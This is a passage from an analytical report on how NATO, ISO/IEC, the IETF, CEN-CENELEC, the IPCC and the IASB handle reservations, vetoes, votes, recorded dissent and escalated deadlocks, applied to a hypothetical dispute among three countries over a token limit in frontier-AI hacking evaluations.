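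The drawback is that allies can ratify the same standard and still do different things. All four ratifying replies count equally, including the two with reservations and the two with no date. A standard could meet its promulgation criteria even if every ally that ratified it excluded something. The number of ratifications therefore does not show how many forces apply the whole standard, or whether they apply it at all yet.

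Even a few reservations can seriously weaken a standard meant to make scores comparable. Suppose the ten members of NAAIMES adopted the 50-million-token clause, but three of them used reservations to set limits that differed from the clause and from each other. Only the 21 pairs among the other seven members would have the same limit, so more than half of the 45 possible pairs would be incomparable. If the three had instead excluded a rule about the layout of reports, their scores would still be comparable.

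AAP-03 is more permissive than the Vienna Convention, under which a state makes its reservations when it joins a treaty. An ally may update its reply to a STANAG at any time, and must do so if it finds it cannot implement the standard as it said it would. An ally could therefore ratify a standard in full, then add a reservation years later after discovering the cost of implementing it. AAP-03 gives other allies no way to reject a reservation, and it does not specify any parts of a standard that an ally must accept.

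The veto and the reservation probably make each other more acceptable to allies. Allies rarely need to block a rule that they can avoid applying, and they can accept each other's exceptions because they can block anything that worries them seriously. This is an inference from the procedure, since AAP-03 contains no figures on how often allies object. If it is right, governments that copied NATO's process but banned reservations might see more vetoes, and would then have to remove the veto as well.

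Allies can use both powers again when a standard is revised. A tasking authority can approve minor amendments itself, but a change that affects how people use a standard needs a new ratification. Raising a token limit from 50 million to 100 million would presumably require one.

### NATO and AI testing

NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021 with six principles for responsible use, including reliability. Under that principle, the alliance promised to test the safety, security and robustness of AI systems throughout their life cycles, using either NATO or national certification procedures. Allies can therefore keep the promise by each certifying systems in their own way, without agreeing on a common test.

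NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022 to help put the principles into practice and to serve as a forum for allies. The board began work on an AI certification standard in February 2023. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023), the board was due to finish the standard by the end of that year. The standard was to include quality controls and help companies and institutions check that new projects complied with international law and NATO's values.

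NATO does not appear to have announced that the standard is complete. In *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), an adviser at NATO headquarters still listed turning the principles into standards, assessments and toolkits among the board's roles. McDermid, in a later commentary for the NATO Association of Canada, writes that the alliance has no overarching standard for monitoring whether allies reduce bias in military AI. NATO (2025) approved a public Data Quality Framework, which gives guidance on data but not on how to test a model.

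NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 distinguishes frontier models, which can do many complex tasks, from AI designed for a single purpose. NATO wants an alliance-wide system for testing and evaluating AI that draws on test centres linked to its innovation agency, DIANA. It also plans to develop a "baseline recommendation of best practices" for testing and certification. That wording suggests something closer to a voluntary STANREC than to a binding commitment, although the strategy mentions neither.

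NATO already uses AI without a common evaluation standard. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* reports that the system, an AI-enabled platform that connects command systems, was tested in several exercises and received full security accreditation. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it was giving NATO institutions access to advanced models for cyber defence. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* reports that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month for this work. A month at that level would cover 6,000 attempts at a hacking task under the 50-million-token clause, so the price of tokens alone would hardly prevent NATO from testing at the higher limit.

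NATO also tested AI-enabled targeting in Latvia in late October 2026, with more than 30 countries and more than 100 companies taking part. IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting* describes the event as experimentation, with no commitment to buy anything. Exercises like this can show whether a system works for a particular purpose, but they don't give allies a common score for a model or a rule for obtaining that score.

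There is a military case for such a rule. *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Eurasia Review, warns that identical models may behave differently on different countries' computers. For example, one computer might receive a safety check in time while a busier one reaches its time limit and follows a fallback rule. It also cites an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times, with the setting for random variation at zero, and got 80 different answers. When the researchers changed the software so that its calculations no longer depended on how it grouped requests, all 1,000 answers matched.

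The experiment shows that A and B could use the same model, prompt and token limit and still get different outputs, although these were text answers and the differences did not necessarily matter. The article recommends replaying identical mission inputs on allied systems under controlled stress, to check that safety limits hold on all of them. A standard for this test would fall under NATO's rules for STANAGs because its purpose would be to help forces operate together. Any ally could therefore block it or enter a reservation on part of it.

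No AI evaluation standard is publicly known to have gone through AAP-03. NATO restricts access to some of its standards, so one could exist without outsiders knowing.

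## How do standards bodies overrule an objection?

A single ally can stop a standard at NATO. Members of ISO and IEC, which write AI standards together, have much less power to do so. A committee's leaders can proceed despite an objection, and the finished draft then goes to a vote that the objector can lose.

The rules are in the 2026 edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1. The voters are national standards bodies, such as France's AFNOR. A national body that participates actively in a committee and must vote is called a P-member. Suppose countries A, B and C each have a P-member on a committee with seven other countries. The draft allows 50 million tokens per attempt at a hacking task, and C still wants 2.5 million.

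### The chair decides whether there is consensus

The committee circulates its draft for comments, normally for eight weeks, and has to respond to every comment. It may repeat this process for several drafts. The chair, who has no vote, decides when the P-members have reached consensus, after consulting the committee's manager and, if necessary, the project leader.

Under the ISO/IEC definition, consensus requires that there is no sustained opposition and that the committee has tried to take every party's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments.

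An objection counts as sustained opposition only if its supporters raised it at a minuted meeting, an important part of the interests concerned maintains it, and it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee agrees on. The leadership decides case by case which interests are "concerned". C is only one country in ten, but if its companies built half the models the standard covers, a chair could reasonably treat C as an important interest.

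If the leadership decides that C's objection falls short of sustained opposition, it records the objection and continues work on the draft. If it decides that the opposition is sustained, it must first hear C and try in good faith to resolve the disagreement. If they still disagree, the leadership can record the objection and continue, because even sustained opposition is not a veto.

These provisions are not fully consistent. The introduction to the Directives describes consensus as requiring "the resolution of substantial objections", and the definition requires an absence of sustained opposition, yet a chair may find consensus while C is still objecting. In practice the chair decides whether there is consensus, because responsibility for that judgement "rests entirely with the leadership".

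When the secretariat proposes to put a draft to a vote, two P-members can delay the vote and force a meeting by objecting within eight weeks, so an objecting member needs only one ally. If the meeting doesn't reach agreement, the committee has to circulate another draft. If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus on a revised draft, the chair may rely on a two-thirds vote of the P-members.

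Delay can help an objector because projects have a deadline. ISO (2026) told its members in a May circular that every project, apart from preliminary work, must reach approval within 36 months. An International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. A project that misses its deadline ends automatically, so the default outcome is no standard, which C prefers to the 50-million-token clause. One round of comments, disagreement, an online meeting and redrafting could take about nine months if everyone used the full time allowed. But C can delay the project past its deadline only if the chair keeps finding that there is no consensus.

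### Ten members vote

Once the chair is satisfied, every national body in the organisation has 12 weeks to vote on what is now called the enquiry draft, whether or not it sits on the committee. The idea of sustained opposition no longer applies, and the result depends on the count. The draft passes if it meets both of these conditions:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour
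- no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative

Abstentions do not count, nor do negative votes without technical comments. A national body may not make a vote in favour conditional on changes to the text. If it finds the draft unacceptable, it must vote against it and give technical reasons.

The table shows some possible results for the committee of ten P-members if no other national body votes.

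| Votes | In favour | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for, 2 against | 80% | 20% | Passes |
| 7 for, 3 against | 70% | 30% | Fails |
| 5 for, 2 against, 3 abstentions | 71% | 29% | Fails |
| 7 for, 3 against, one of them without technical reasons | 78% | 22% | Passes |

When only P-members vote, the limit on negative votes is the stricter condition, because it requires at least 75% of votes to be in favour. Three opponents can defeat a draft in a committee of ten, so C needs two allies. If three members abstain to stay out of the quarrel, C needs only one, so their abstention makes it easier for C to block the draft.

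In a very small committee, C could block a draft alone. If only A, B and C voted, and only C voted against, a third of the votes would be negative and the draft would fail. The ISO/IEC formula removes a lone objector's veto only when at least four members cast votes that count, so a small group of governments that copied it could restore the veto unintentionally.

Votes from outside the committee can also change the result, so a country that took no part in the drafting could decide the token limit. The 7–3 draft passes if two other national bodies support it, because exactly a quarter of the votes (3 of 12) are then negative. The 8–2 draft fails if one other body opposes it, because 27% (3 of 11) are then negative.

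The requirement for technical reasons is fairly easy to meet. C could argue that the tasks are too easy at 50 million tokens to separate one model from another, which is clearly a technical point. Its case would be weaker if it said only that the tests cost too much. If it is unclear whether C's comments are technical, the committee manager has two weeks to contact C. If they can't agree, the question goes to the technical management board, the senior body that oversees all the committees' work.

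### After the ballot

After a successful ballot, the working group considers the comments, and the secretariat reports the result to all national bodies with its observations on each comment. If the draft needs no technical changes, it can go straight to publication. Otherwise the chair can circulate it for another vote or register it as a final draft, on which national bodies have six weeks to vote.

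The same two conditions apply to the final vote. If the draft passes, the committee cannot make technical changes to it, so it keeps any new comments for the standard's next review. C therefore has its best chance of changing the number in the early drafts. This is why ISO/IEC ask national bodies to make their positions clear early.

If the final draft fails, it returns to the committee, which considers the technical reasons behind the negative votes. The committee can submit a modified draft, cancel the project or publish a Technical Specification, which it can use while it lacks agreement on an International Standard. A blocking minority can therefore stop a draft without ending work on the subject.

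### Appeals

A national body that believes a committee has acted wrongly can appeal. An appeal against a subcommittee's decision goes to the parent technical committee. The next appeal goes to the technical management board, and the last to the council board of ISO or IEC, whose decision is final. At each step the national body has eight weeks from the decision to lodge its appeal. The technical management board must take up an appeal at its next meeting, and the council board must decide within 12 weeks of receiving one.

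A P-member can appeal against a committee's action or inaction if it considers this contrary to the organisation's rules, or not in the best interests of international trade or of public concerns such as safety, health or the environment. An appeal against a decision on a draft is eligible only if it involves a question of principle, or if the contents of the draft might damage the reputation of ISO or IEC.

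An appeal arguing that 50 million tokens is a bad number would probably not qualify. C would have a better case if the chair had refused to hear its sustained opposition, since ISO and IEC recognise a right to be heard. C could also argue that a dispute about secret test questions is a matter of principle, but the boards would decide whether to accept that.

Work continues during an appeal, up to and including the final vote, so C cannot use an appeal to stop the drafting or prevent a ballot. Publication would presumably wait, because the rule extends only to the approval stage. National bodies have appealed before, notably in 2008 over Office Open XML, Microsoft's document format.

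### Which rules apply to AI testing standards?

The ISO/IEC committee for AI is SC 42, a subcommittee of the joint committee for information technology, JTC 1. It previously worked under a separate JTC 1 supplement to the Directives. The single 2026 edition, which took effect on 5 October 2026, replaced that supplement and those of ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Newsletter No.10 (Q2 2026)* (2026) also reported the change. The rules on consensus, ballots and appeals described above now apply to SC 42, but the committee did much of its current work under the previous ones. An appeal against one of its decisions would go first to JTC 1.

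SC 42 already has a group working on tests. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, published by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in November 2025, listed four parts of the ISO/IEC TS 42119 series. An overview of testing AI systems and a part on verification and validation were close to publication. The committee was still developing parts on red teaming and on assessing the quality of generative AI systems that produce text from text prompts. Red teaming is one of the subjects that NAAIMES left out of its best-practice document, so an SC 42 standard could fill part of that gap.

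The ETUC newsletter reported in February 2026 that SC 42 had also approved a new project on evaluating large language models, ISO/IEC 26200, which is to define testing methods and criteria for assessing performance. The committee was also working on ways to measure the accuracy of language-processing systems and on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Members were voting on whether to start a project on checking whether AI systems give functionally correct results.

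Under the 2026 Directives, a new project needs the support of two-thirds of the P-members that vote, and at least four or five of those supporters must nominate experts. A single government cannot start a standard alone and normally cannot prevent one.

These projects cover broad subjects, and their descriptions don't show whether any draft would set something as specific as a token limit. The drafts are confidential while work continues, so outsiders can't easily tell how often SC 42's leaders have gone ahead despite an objection, or whether the objectors were right.

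### Answering an objection without accepting it

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, relies more on argument and less on counting votes. Anyone may join its working groups, and people take part as individuals, not as representatives of countries, so a chair has no fixed list of members whose votes could settle a question.

Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014) explains how chairs should look for "rough consensus". A group must address every objection but does not have to accommodate them all. If it goes ahead despite an objection, someone should be able to explain its reasons to the objector.

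Resnick uses two extreme cases to show how little the number of supporters matters. If a hundred people support a proposal and five have found a technical problem that nobody has answered, the group may not have rough consensus. If five people support it and a hundred oppose it, the group may still have rough consensus, provided it has already dealt with every objection the hundred raised. This approach protects a group from a company that recruits people to outnumber everyone else. Participants sometimes hum to show which option they prefer, but Resnick sees humming as a way to start a discussion about the remaining objections.

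C objects that a higher limit would break the comparison with earlier results. An IETF chair could not dismiss this objection merely because the nine others disagreed. The group would have to answer it, perhaps by asking testers to record which tasks a model had already finished after 2.5 million tokens. Once the group had a good answer, C would lose, however many allies it had. In an ISO/IEC ballot, C and two allies could defeat the draft even if the other seven found their technical reasons unconvincing.

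The IETF approach depends heavily on a chair whose technical judgement people trust. Such a chair is easier to find for an internet protocol than for a dispute about whether governments should reveal secret test questions, which is partly about national interests. The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, also lets its groups proceed despite dissent.

### Europe tries to speed up its AI standards

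The European Union's AI Act shows what can happen when consensus takes longer than lawmakers expected. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, and relies on standards for much of the technical detail. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, to write these standards. The two organisations bring together the national standards bodies of 34 countries.

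The standards carry more legal weight than most. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it reviews each finished standard and can cite it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard is then legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. In *Speed vs Safety* (2025), the law firm CMS points out the resulting tension that companies must comply with the Act but can usually choose whether to follow a standard.

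The work was due in August 2025. That April, CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that it would extend into 2026. A presentation published by the Council of the EU noted that consensus takes time and that many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting standards. The December 2025 ETUC newsletter reported that Commission officials attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. If they were right, changing the decision rule would address only part of the problem.

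On 30 September 2025, the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC, which supervises their standards programme, postponed new AI projects that the Commission had not requested. At a meeting on 14–16 October, it adopted two controversial measures. A small drafting group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft passed its public enquiry, the stage at which national members vote and anyone in their countries can comment, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual final vote.

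The drafting group changed who controlled the text. Working groups would still receive the six drafts, but only "for information and final comments". After the board's change, an expert in a working group could no longer count on holding up a draft by objecting. National bodies kept their vote at the enquiry, so a large enough minority of countries could still block a draft.

ISO/IEC drafts can also skip the final vote and go straight from a successful enquiry to publication, but only if the committee has decided that they need no technical changes. Under the European measure, comments from the enquiry would be addressed in the next version of the standard, so the first version could be published with an error even after a country had correctly pointed it out.

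### The protest and the replies

On 23 October, leaders of several AI standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus-building process. They objected that handing the drafts to handpicked experts violated the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation (MLex, *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*, 2025).

CEN and CENELEC replied the same day. In MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025), they defended the change as an exceptional step to deliver the standards on time. In their fuller defence, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they called the measures temporary and argued that the process stayed open because working groups could comment and every national member could take part in the enquiry. They aimed to have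 the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

The two sides were partly defending different stages of the process. The project leaders wanted the experts in the working groups to agree on a text before it advanced, while CEN and CENELEC pointed out that countries could reject it later. Because a national body has to accept or reject dozens of pages at once, a vote can stop a bad draft but is poorly suited to repairing it. The critics therefore had a reasonable point even though the enquiry remained open.

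According to ETUC's November newsletter, the chair of JTC 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee responsible for AI, prepared a plan to carry out the measures while taking the experts' concerns into account. Commission officials supported the board at the committee's meeting in Copenhagen later that month. The committee's new calendar also set strict time limits for resolving comments, a substantial change for a committee then working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its risk management draft.

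In a separate dispute, Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the Ombudsman that the public could not see the affiliations of the people drafting the AI standards or the minutes of their meetings. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission replied that it had no vote in the committee, did not draft the standards and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The complaint predated the October measures, but knowing the drafters' affiliations is more important when a smaller group has more control over the text.

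### A unanimous draft that failed its vote

The first standard to reach the enquiry was EN 18286, on how providers of AI systems should manage quality. Its working group had unanimously agreed on the draft on 14 October 2025, the day the Technical Board began its meeting, but national members voted it down in the enquiry, which closed in January 2026. The draft met neither of the European criteria, which are the number of members in favour and a count weighted by population. The committee received 1,288 comments.

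The experts had agreed unanimously, but that did not guarantee their countries' support. Governments setting rules for frontier AI tests could face the same problem if their testing institutes agreed on a method that ministries then rejected. But a full working group had written this text in the usual way, so the result is not evidence against the small drafting group. The volume of comments shows that members wanted many changes, but not how many were important.

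Since the enquiry had failed, CEN and CENELEC could not use their new power to skip the final vote. The working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to discuss the comments. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* confirms that the draft passed that month. The countries that had stopped the first version delayed the standard by less than five months and got another round of work on it.

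CEN and CENELEC had published the standard by the end of July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records that the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, exactly a year after the working group's unanimous agreement.

Meanwhile, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, had postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August. In the regulation's recitals, the European Union (2026) cites the delayed preparation of standards as one reason why complying had become a heavier burden than expected. Slow agreement on the standards thus helped delay protections that the EU had already written into law.

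The remaining standards were moving more slowly. The cover of CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the risk management draft went to enquiry only in May 2026. A list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, compiled after EN 18286 came out, still had that draft and the first part of the trustworthiness framework under development. The only requested standard known to have been completed by then had gone through a working group, a failed enquiry and a final vote. It is therefore too early to judge whether the October measures saved time overall.

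CEN and CENELEC have since looked for a more lasting way to work faster. On 6 November 2026, they announced the European Agile Specification, a new type of document meant to bring technical solutions to market more quickly while preserving consensus. Unlike the October 2025 measures, it is not limited to AI.

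## What does a recorded dissent accomplish?

An ISO/IEC committee can record an objection and proceed, but its drafts are confidential, so few outsiders learn what the objector said. Two other bodies publish disagreement more openly: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments approve summaries of climate science, and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), where experts vote on rules for companies' financial statements.

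Printing a dissent might preserve information and warn users about a text's weak points. It might also give members an easy way to avoid compromise. The climate and accounting cases suggest that the effect depends largely on how difficult or damaging it is for a member to dissent.

### How the IPCC records differing views

Scientists write the IPCC's reports, which can run to more than 1,000 pages. Government delegates then go through a short summary line by line, while the scientists check that each change still fits the evidence.

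Principle 10 of the IPCC's rules (1998) requires governments to use "all best endeavours" to reach consensus. If they can't agree on a report, they explain their differing views, and the panel records a view if its holder asks. Disagreements about scientific, technical or socio-economic matters go into the document itself, and those about policy or procedure go into the report of the session. The food-standards commission Codex Alimentarius similarly notes objections in its meeting reports. Hughes dates the IPCC's rule on recording views to 1991 in *The Politics of Approval*.

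According to slides by the panel's chair, Skea (2025), lead authors must record any scientifically or technically valid view they cannot reconcile with the consensus. A government's view, by contrast, goes on record only if the government wants it to.

A dissent often doesn't reach the people who read the summary. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, reports that delegates are reluctant to see their country named in a summary and usually ask for a note in the minutes instead. Governments may also agree to delete the disputed passage, and then readers see neither the finding nor the objection. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write one IPCC report, recalled that governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. They became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign.

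### Two objections to one report

In October 2018, governments met in South Korea to approve a summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of global warming. Saudi Arabia objected to a passage stating that countries' pledges to cut emissions were too weak to limit warming to 1.5°C. *S. Arabia backs down from blocking UN climate report* (Hood, 2018) describes six hours of fruitless negotiation on the last morning. When talks reach an impasse, those presiding may overrule a small number of objecting countries and note their objection in a footnote. An unnamed participant said Saudi Arabia gave way just as they were about to do this. A week earlier, an IPCC spokesman had said that governments are rarely willing to have their name "on the bottom of the page with an asterisk".

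If the participant was right, Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection because it feared being on record in a footnote, after hours of talks had failed to persuade it. This helped the panel agree, but the summary's readers never got Saudi Arabia's reasons, which a recorded dissent is supposed to preserve.

The United States dissented more mildly at the same meeting. It let the summary through, then had a statement added to the meeting report that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. According to Third World Network, the main reason was that governments had not negotiated the full underlying report line by line. The statement does not appear to have led to any revision of the summary. Its main complaint was about the process, so it gave the authors little to correct. At the next UN climate conference, as De Pryck notes, the United States joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia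 in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report.

### A timetable can't have a footnote

The IPCC has had more trouble handling disagreement about its own schedule. In late 2025, many governments wanted the next reports ready for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to study the drafts. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that the governments failed to agree, approved a measure to keep work going in 2026 and postponed the decision on the timeline to the next session. Under Principle 10, they could have settled a procedural question using the regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, one of the IPCC's two parent bodies.

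A report can print two readings of the same evidence, but it can have only one deadline. The 50-million-token clause is more like the deadline, because the standard needs a single number. Countries A and B can record why C prefers 2.5 million tokens, but that doesn't settle which number to use.

### The IASB demands reasons

Under the IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook* (2026), the IASB "does not operate as a consensus body". A new standard needs eight votes if the board has 13 or fewer members and nine if it has 14. Abstaining counts as voting against. A board of 14 can therefore adopt a standard that five members oppose.

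Members who vote against a standard must explain why, and the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the board, publishes their opinions alongside the board's reasoning. A member can't dissent from only part of a standard. Members are supposed to ask whether the standard as a whole would improve financial reporting, and the Foundation describes the hurdle to dissenting as "deliberately high". A dissenting opinion should cover only the matters that caused the member to vote against the standard.

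The IASB's *Dissenting Opinions from Sale or Contribution of Assets* (2014) provides an example. Suppose a company sells one of its businesses to a joint venture that it half owns, for a profit of $40 million. An amendment the board issued in September 2014 required the company to report the full $40 million. Three members, Kabureck, Lloyd and Ochi, voted against it. Kabureck agreed that the company had given up control of the business, but thought the accounting should be different because the seller still had a stake in the buyer. Outsiders own only half of the joint venture, so one could argue that only $20 million of the profit came from them.

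Fifteen months later, the board postponed the amendment indefinitely. IAS Plus' *IASB publishes editorial corrections to reflect deferred September 2014 amendments* (2015) records that the decision was unanimous. Companies no longer had to apply the rule that the three members had opposed, but the board had not adopted their view. The IASB explained that related questions had come up, which it would deal with in a wider project, and that it did not want companies to change their accounting twice in a short period. This explanation does not support treating the dissents as an early warning.

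Some dissenters want a stricter rule. In IASB (2007), four members objected to a new standard that let companies split one statement of income into two, which they called "conceptually unsound and unwise". In the IASB's *Dissenting opinions* on IFRS 6, a standard for mineral exploration, four members objected to letting companies keep their existing accounting methods. Country A might write a similar dissent if the AI committee let every institute choose its own token limit.

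Researchers found that dissent at the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the IASB's American counterpart, became less common among members who joined after the board adopted a conceptual framework. This was partly because the board tended to choose people who shared the view of accounting in the framework. Fewer dissents may therefore mean that a board's members think alike, not that its standards have improved. At the IASB, negative comment letters from outsiders make the board more likely to abandon a proposal, but those letters arrive before the standard is final. No study appears to have measured whether a dissent published with a finished standard makes a later revision more likely.

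### The AI Safety Report leaves the decision to its chair

The closest example in AI is the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on general-purpose AI that governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues published the second edition in February 2026. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on the draft. The listed nominating governments include China but not the United States.

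The panel gave "technical feedback only". The writers, working under the chair, Yoshua Bengio, had full discretion over the content and used reviewers' comments where they thought it appropriate, so a government's nominee can't block a sentence. The report also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any supporting government. The disclaimer makes it easier for people who disagree to take part, but readers can't tell who disagrees with what.

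Under the earlier rules for the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair and secretariat first sought consensus among the panel's members, and the chair decided if they failed. Members who still disagreed after seeing a near-final version could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Those rules covered the first report and were due for review before any further ones. The 2026 edition's description of its review process does not mention an option to record dissent.

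Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that the report gathers evidence and was never meant to form a consensus. That makes it easier to accept one person having the final say, since the report doesn't require any government to act. Governments would probably want more control over a standard they had promised to apply. For the UN's scientific panel on AI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed both notes of dissent and a vote. An advisory council would aim for consensus on each report but could approve it by a two-thirds majority.

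### Who reads the dissent?

The IASB preserves information best because its dissenters have to give reasons. But it records only objections strong enough to make a member vote against a whole standard. A member who dislikes one paragraph but votes in favour is not supposed to use a dissenting opinion to complain about it. The IPCC's rule can capture an objection to a single sentence, but governments have to ask for the objection to be recorded and usually prefer not to appear in the record.

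Whether readers learn of a dissent depends on where it appears. A reader of an IPCC summary would notice a footnote, but would have to look up the meeting report to find the American statement. IASB dissents accompany a standard but are not part of it, and the Foundation wants people to be able to apply the standard without the accompanying material. An accountant could follow the 2014 amendment correctly and never learn that three board members had opposed it. Staff who run AI tests could likewise miss C's objection if it were recorded only in a committee's minutes. It would be better placed next to the clause, with a short reference to it in every report that uses the 50-million-token limit.

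Recorded dissents can also help the IASB when it reviews a standard. It must review every new standard or major amendment, normally starting within five years of the date it takes effect. It then returns to matters that were contentious during drafting, and old dissents are an obvious place to find them. Five years would be far too long to wait before reviewing a token limit, given how quickly AISI's estimates of what models can do have changed.

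### Does dissent replace compromise?

The American statement of 2018 supports the worry that members will dissent instead of compromising. The United States avoided a fight over the summary and kept its freedom to resist the report later. Saudi Arabia's retreat supports the opposite view, since it apparently accepted the text to avoid a more embarrassing form of dissent. A committee could reduce dissents by making them more embarrassing, but it would also lose some of the objections it most needs to hear.

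Under the rule for agreeing without a veto, Country C would have to test at 50 million tokens however well it argued its dissent, so it would still have good reason to bargain before the vote. Dissenters at the IPCC and the IASB are in a different position, because the IPCC's summaries don't oblige governments to act and IASB members don't run the companies that apply their standards.

A and B might stop compromising once they know that C can't block the clause, because they can offer to record its objection instead of changing anything. The IASB partly addresses this problem by having members announce at a public meeting that they intend to dissent, and by showing the other members the draft dissent before the ballot is complete. Under a similar procedure, A and B would at least have to read C's case while they could still act on it.

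The IASB's ban on partial dissent would work badly for an AI testing standard. C may agree with everything in the standard about logs, graders and reporting, and it shouldn't have to vote against all of that to challenge one number.

### What C should write

A dissent on a test will be most useful if others can check it. It should include the disputed clause, the evidence against it, a proposed alternative test, and the result that would settle the disagreement.

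| Part | Too vague to use | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | "The cyber section" | The limit of 50 million tokens per attempt at each hacking task |
| Evidence | "The limit is too high" | AISI keeps a low limit partly because success rates are otherwise too high for its tasks to yield a usable measurement |
| Alternative test | "A more suitable limit" | 2.5 million tokens for the main score, and a separate test at 50 million on harder tasks |
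| Deciding result | None | Scores for five leading models on the same 70 tasks at both limits |

C should say in advance how it will interpret that result. If a model completes 90% of 70 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, counting one result per task. If all five models score between 89% and 92% at 50 million tokens but are far apart at 2.5 million, C is right that the higher limit hides differences between them. If they are also far apart at 50 million, C should drop this objection. At the price per token that AISI reported, running all five models five times on every task under both limits would cost at most about $78,000. The members could share that cost and perhaps have the result before they vote.

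Some evidence will be harder to share. If C's case depends on secret test questions, it could publish the scores and let trusted institutes inspect the questions.

C's wish to keep its results comparable over time is a matter of priorities, which no experiment can settle. C should put it in a separate part of the dissent and say that it concerns priorities. Otherwise, A and B could run the experiment, win the technical argument and wrongly assume they had answered the whole objection.

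## What happens when a deadlock is referred upward?

If A wants 50 million tokens, B wants 10 million and C wants 2.5 million, they have no agreed clause to dissent from, so they have to send the dispute to a more senior body.

Referring a deadlock to a higher body can change three things. The people who receive the dispute may have more authority, so they can trade one issue against another and commit their institutions to the result. They may use a voting rule that makes it harder for objectors to block a decision. The higher body may also have different members, so that a government that blocked agreement in the first body has no seat. If none of these changes, the second body will probably get stuck at the same point as the first.

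Four disputes from outside AI show what each change can do. They concern the defence of Turkey, the capital that banks must hold, genetically modified (GM) crops and a format for office documents.

| Dispute | Who received it | Voting rule there | Time taken | Outcome if they did not decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, 2003: planning to defend Turkey | A committee without France | Consensus of 18 allies | 6 days after three allies blocked the plan | No planning |
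| Basel Committee, 2017: a floor for bank capital | Central bank governors and heads of supervision | None published | 11 months after they postponed their meeting | No new floor |
| EU, 2024: authorising a GM crop | An appeal committee, then the European Commission | Qualified majority, then the Commission alone | 34 days after the appeal committee's vote | The Commission decides |
| ISO/IEC, 2008: appeals over Office Open XML | The two organisations' technical boards | Two-thirds of votes cast | About 11 weeks after the deadline for appeals | The appeals fail |

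### NATO leaves France out of the room

In early February 2003, with war in Iraq approaching, the United States proposed that NATO start planning how to protect neighbouring Turkey. The proposal went to the North Atlantic Council, where all 19 allies had a seat. According to NATO (2022), nobody disputed the commitment to defend Turkey, but France, Germany and Belgium thought early moves could affect the search for a peaceful solution at the United Nations.

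NATO's Secretary General, Lord Robertson, started a silence procedure on 6 February. RFE/RL (2003), the American-funded broadcaster, reported that planning would have begun automatically if nobody had objected by 10 February. The three governments objected, so planning could not begin until all 19 allies agreed.

Turkey formally asked for consultations the same morning, and the allies argued for several more days. On 16 February Robertson concluded that the Council could make no further progress. The allies then took the matter to the Defence Planning Committee, which included every ally except France, because France had left NATO's integrated military structure in 1966. RFE/RL reported an agreement 13 hours after the ambassadors had started meeting that morning. The committee asked NATO's military authorities for advice on sending surveillance aircraft, missile defences and protection against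 chemical and biological weapons. Three days later it authorised the measures.

The committee had no more authority than the Council, which NATO calls its most important decision-making body. The Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* (2004) points out that, like the Council, it worked by consensus, so Germany or Belgium could still have stopped the plan. Germany was willing to grant Turkey's request and dropped its opposition. Belgium, now isolated, gave way too.

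The change of members therefore broke the deadlock, though Turkey's own request for protection may have helped. Turkey had made that request by 16 February, and it was harder for an ally to refuse than an American proposal.

Belgium gained something by holding out. The ambassadors discussed its proposed amendments at length, and a reporter at NATO's press conference that evening said Belgium had cared most about a link to the United Nations. In the NATO decision sheet, the allies described the planning as consistent with the UN's efforts, limited it to Turkey's defence and left the decision on deployment for later. The sheet does not show which of these phrases came from Belgium.

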